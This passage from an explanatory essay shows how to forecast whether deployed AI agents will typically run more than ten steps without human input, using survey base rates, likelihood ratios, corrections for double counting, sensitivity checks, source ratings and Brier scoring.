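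In the survey, the "user" could also be another program. An agent that waits for a program's input after eight steps therefore counts as running ten or fewer steps, even though no person has intervened. Only about 8% of the deployed agents mainly served other software, so this would matter only if the result were close.

The survey may never be repeated. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems, but an audit that counted steps in agents' logs would answer a different question. The forecaster should decide now that the forecast question is void unless a repeat with the same wording and at least 50 answers appears by June 2028. A minimum is needed because small samples can mislead. Even with 60 answers, as in 2025, a true share of 45% would have about an 18% chance of appearing as a majority.

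The choice of survey alone can decide the answer. Millares reports in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (2026) that most of the leaders Caylent surveyed already claim to run agents autonomously in production, so a forecaster using that survey could answer yes today. Caylent asked leaders about whole organisations, while the Berkeley researchers asked builders about one agent each.

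### A prior from a base rate

The answer will be yes only if the share of agents that run more than ten steps rises by over 18 points in about two years. The forecaster can check how often comparable figures have changed that fast, using three of the surveys described earlier that each measured the same thing twice.

| Survey figure | Measured change | Change over two years at the same pace | More than 18 points? |
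|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms scaling agents (McKinsey) | 13 points in a year | 26 points | Yes |
| US firms using any AI (Census Bureau) | 4 points in eight months | 12 points | No |
| Organisations with agents in production (Confluent) | 3 points in a year | 6 points | No |

One in three is a base rate of 33%, but three cases are very few. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That makes two out of five, so the prior is 40%.

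Another forecaster could reasonably get a different prior by choosing other surveys. These three measure adoption, not autonomy, and steady growth over two years is an assumption. The detailed answers from 2025 are also inconclusive. About 47% of the agents ran four steps or fewer, which leaves roughly 21% that ran between five and ten. If nearly all of that middle group moved up one band, the answer would be yes even if no other agents did. However, Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, not just a stopgap.

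A forecaster who raises the prior because models keep improving will count that improvement twice, since test results enter the calculation later as evidence.

### Five pieces of evidence

Suppose the forecaster has collected five pieces of evidence by spring 2027. The fall in the fourth row resembles the one between VentureBeat's July and August 2026 surveys, and the other four pieces are imaginary.

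| Evidence | Probability if the answer is yes | Probability if the answer is no | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor reports a record benchmark score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| An independent retest of the same model finds better consistency | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| More customers announce that they use agents | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 |
| Fewer firms allow changes that no person has reviewed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
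| The press widely reports an incident | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

Record scores and customer announcements get likelihood ratios near 1 because they would almost certainly appear either way. The same is true of some survey results. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that all 500 executives in CrewAI's survey planned to expand their use of agents, and that nearly three-quarters called deployment a "critical priority" or "strategic imperative". A survey by an agent vendor is very unlikely to find much else, so the forecaster can leave it out.

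The retest gets the largest ratio because it bears on one reason companies limit their agents. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed set step limits because of problem difficulty, delays, and agents' unpredictable planning. A more consistent agent would ease the last of these. Consistency also matters more as runs get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a ten-step run about 90% of the time but a 50-step run only about 60% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations demand more reliability from agents as they give them more autonomy.

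A fall in the share of firms that allow unreviewed changes is more likely if companies are going to stay cautious than if they aren't, so its likelihood ratio is below 1. A change in who answered the survey could also have caused the fall, which is why the ratio isn't lower.

The incident slightly raises the estimate because agents that run for longer without a check have more chances to do something newsworthy. An incident is therefore a little more likely if companies are extending their runs. If the incident also made companies more cautious, that should show up in the surveys.

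The five ratios multiply to about 2.08. The prior odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, so the posterior odds are about 1.39 and the estimate is 58%.

### Removing double counting

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent once the answer is given. In other words, someone who already knew the answer could learn nothing about one item from another. When two items overlap, the forecaster needs a different formula:

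ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given that A has already happened

The vendor's record score and the retest concern the same model. Once an outside tester has shown how well the model performs, the vendor's score adds very little, so its likelihood ratio given the retest is close to 1. Leaving out the vendor's score lowers the estimate from 58% to 55%.

Press coverage can cause much larger errors. If three news sites covered the retest and the forecaster entered each article as a separate item with a ratio of 2.5, the estimate would rise to 90%. This mistake is easy to make. For example, Caylent's publication and the article by Millares describe the same survey, and the Machine Learning Times reprinted VentureBeat's account of its June results. Forecasters can avoid the mistake by tracing each item to the people who collected the data and counting each data collection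 once.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem on a larger scale in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They had 888,328 forecasts about world politics, but on only 380 questions. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers treated the data as 380 observations.

Overlap is harder to see when one event causes another. A frightening incident might lead companies to bring back human review, so the incident and the fall in unreviewed changes would be partly the same evidence. Given the incident, the forecaster might think a fall likely in both worlds and change its probabilities there to 0.5 and 0.6. The ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.83, and the estimate using all five items would rise from 58% to 66%. Removing double counting can therefore move a forecast in either direction.

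### Finding the item that decides the answer

To see which number matters most, the forecaster restores the vendor's score and then makes one change at a time.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Leave out the customer announcements | 57% |
| Leave out the vendor's score | 55% |
| Leave out the incident | 54% |
| Leave out the fall in unreviewed changes | 70% |
| Leave out the retest | 36% |
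| Keep the retest but cut its ratio from 2.5 to 1.5 | 45% |

The retest is the only item whose removal would lower the estimate below 50%. Reducing its ratio to less than about 1.8 would also do so.

A ratio of 1.5 is reasonable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a different harness could produce quite different reliability results. If the retest used only one harness, its finding may not apply to the systems that companies run. A forecaster might then give such a finding a probability of 0.45 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no, which produces the ratio of 1.5.

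The forecaster should therefore spend the next hour checking how many tasks the retest had, how often the tester repeated them and which harness the agent used, instead of wasting it on more customer announcements.

This retest is hypothetical. In the real evidence so far, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had barely improved. If the retest found no improvement, the probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.8, the ratio would be about 0.63, and the estimate would be 26% instead of 58%.

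The prior needs to be varied too. With all five original ratios, a prior of 30% gives a forecast of 47%, and a prior of 50% gives 68%. The uncorrected base rate of one in three gives 51%, so even applying Laplace's rule changes the forecast by seven points.

### Rating the sources

A ratio far from 1 is justified only if the source is relevant to the question. The table rates the main kinds of evidence for each part of agent maturity. The lag is the usual time between the events a source measures and its publication. The ratings and lags are rough judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

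| Source | Capability | Reliability | Autonomy granted | Adoption | Usual direction of error | Lag | Check that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score from a vendor | Good | Weak | None | None | Too high | Days | A retest by outsiders |
| Independent test with repeated runs | Good | Good | None | None | Either way | Weeks to months | Logs of the agent's actions |
| Vendor announcement or case study | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Too favourable | Weeks to months | The number of projects that failed |
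| Survey of executives | Weak | Weak | Some | Good | Usually too high | One to six months | The same question to the same companies |
| Survey of people who build agents | Weak | Some | Good | Weak | Towards successful projects | Up to a year | A sample that includes abandoned projects |
| A developer's usage logs | Some | Some | Good | Good, for one product | Too much apparent supervision | Days to months | The number of users and tasks |
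| Count of incidents | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Total too low, trend either way | Days to months | A measure of exposure |
| One well-documented incident | Good, for that action | Weak | Some | Weak | Makes the behaviour look common | Days to months | Outside investigators with access to records |

The table shows a weakness in the worked forecast. The question is how much autonomy companies grant their agents, but the retest, which decides the answer, doesn't measure autonomy. It affects the estimate only if we assume that companies will extend their agents' runs when the agents become more consistent. Companies might instead keep the limit at ten steps and have fewer errors, which is another reason to prefer 1.5 over 2.5. A survey of builders would provide more direct evidence, but its results might arrive too late to help.

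Lags can also make old evidence look new. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which only 6% fully trusted agents with core processes. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. But the leaders answered in July, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so their answers could not reflect experience with either model. The forecaster should date the survey to July and allow for what has changed since.

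The direction of a survey's error often depends on who could take part. Deloitte admitted only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so a forecaster who wants the share of all organisations that have reached that stage would need to know how many Deloitte turned away.

### Recording and scoring the forecast

The forecaster should write down the date, the estimate, the prior, each ratio and the reasons for it. Without this record, forecasters can easily misremember how confident they were.

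When the answer arrives, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecast scores 0, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
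| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 58% gains nothing by exaggerating. Given that belief, a forecast of 58% has an expected score of 0.58 × 0.18 + 0.42 × 0.34, or about 0.24, while a forecast of 80% has a worse expected score of about 0.29. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Rabanser and colleagues use the same score to grade agents' confidence in their own work.

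One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the answer is yes, the forecast of 58% will score better than the forecast of 45%, even if 45% was the better judgement and the yes was a fluke. The forecaster needs dozens of scored questions, and some should resolve within weeks, such as whether the share of companies that allow or plan unreviewed changes will be above 60% in VentureBeat's next survey. Many of the missed predictions described earlier, such as those for SWE-bench scores and time horizons, gave a single figure without a probability, so nobody can score them this way.

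Training and teamwork seem to make forecasts more accurate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found support for both in a two-year contest among university research groups. Friedman and colleagues analysed four years of data from the same project, which randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without an hour of training. Trained people in teams had an average Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.189 for untrained people working alone. The training covered base rates, common biases and extrapolating trends, so the result supports setting a prior from a base rate, but it doesn't show that multiplying likelihood ratios makes forecasts better.

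### Invented ratios and false precision

Critics can object that this procedure makes guesses look like measurements. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". That essay is about the risk of AI destroying humanity, which has no past cases to count. The survey question is easier to forecast because it has at least a rough base rate and because the forecaster can be proved wrong within about a year. But nobody measured the 0.5 and 0.2 for the retest, and a reader who sees only "58%" can't know that.

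The objection is right about the precision. A sceptical forecaster who gives the retest a ratio of 1.5, the fall in unreviewed changes 0.5 and everything else 1 gets an estimate of 33%. A more trusting one who gives the retest 3.5, the fall 0.8, the incident 1.2 and everything else 1 gets 69%. Both sets of ratios are defensible. An honest forecaster would report the 58% with this range and explain that much of the range comes from the different ratios for the retest.

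Words wouldn't necessarily be better than numbers. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding the 888,328 forecasts to the middle of broad bands, as if the forecasters had used phrases such as "likely", and measuring how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Number of bands | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss of accuracy, best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (such as "we judge that it will" or "will not") | 31% | 562% |
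| Three (low, medium or high) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven (from "remote" to "almost certain") | 2% | 40% |

Most people would therefore lose very little accuracy by saying "about 60%" instead of 58%, but much more by saying only "probably". The percentages for the best forecasters are large partly because their original errors were tiny. About three-quarters of the forecasters' estimates were already multiples of five.

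This evidence has limits for forecasts about agents. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the researchers say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The researchers also tested only the final probabilities, not the inputs used to reach them. Someone could reach a useful 58% by intuition and then invent ratios to justify it.

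The better defence of the ratios, which Zlotnick reported, is that written numbers expose disagreements. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 America's Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The person who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion. A number would have revealed the misunderstanding.

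A single number would still hide the reasons for a disagreement. For example, two forecasters who put the survey question at 58% and 45% might agree on the prior and on four of the five items, and differ only on whether to give the retest a ratio of 2.5 or 1.5. If they compare their ratios, they can find this difference and then read the retest's logs, or agree in advance what a second retest on real company tasks would have to show for either of them to change their mind.
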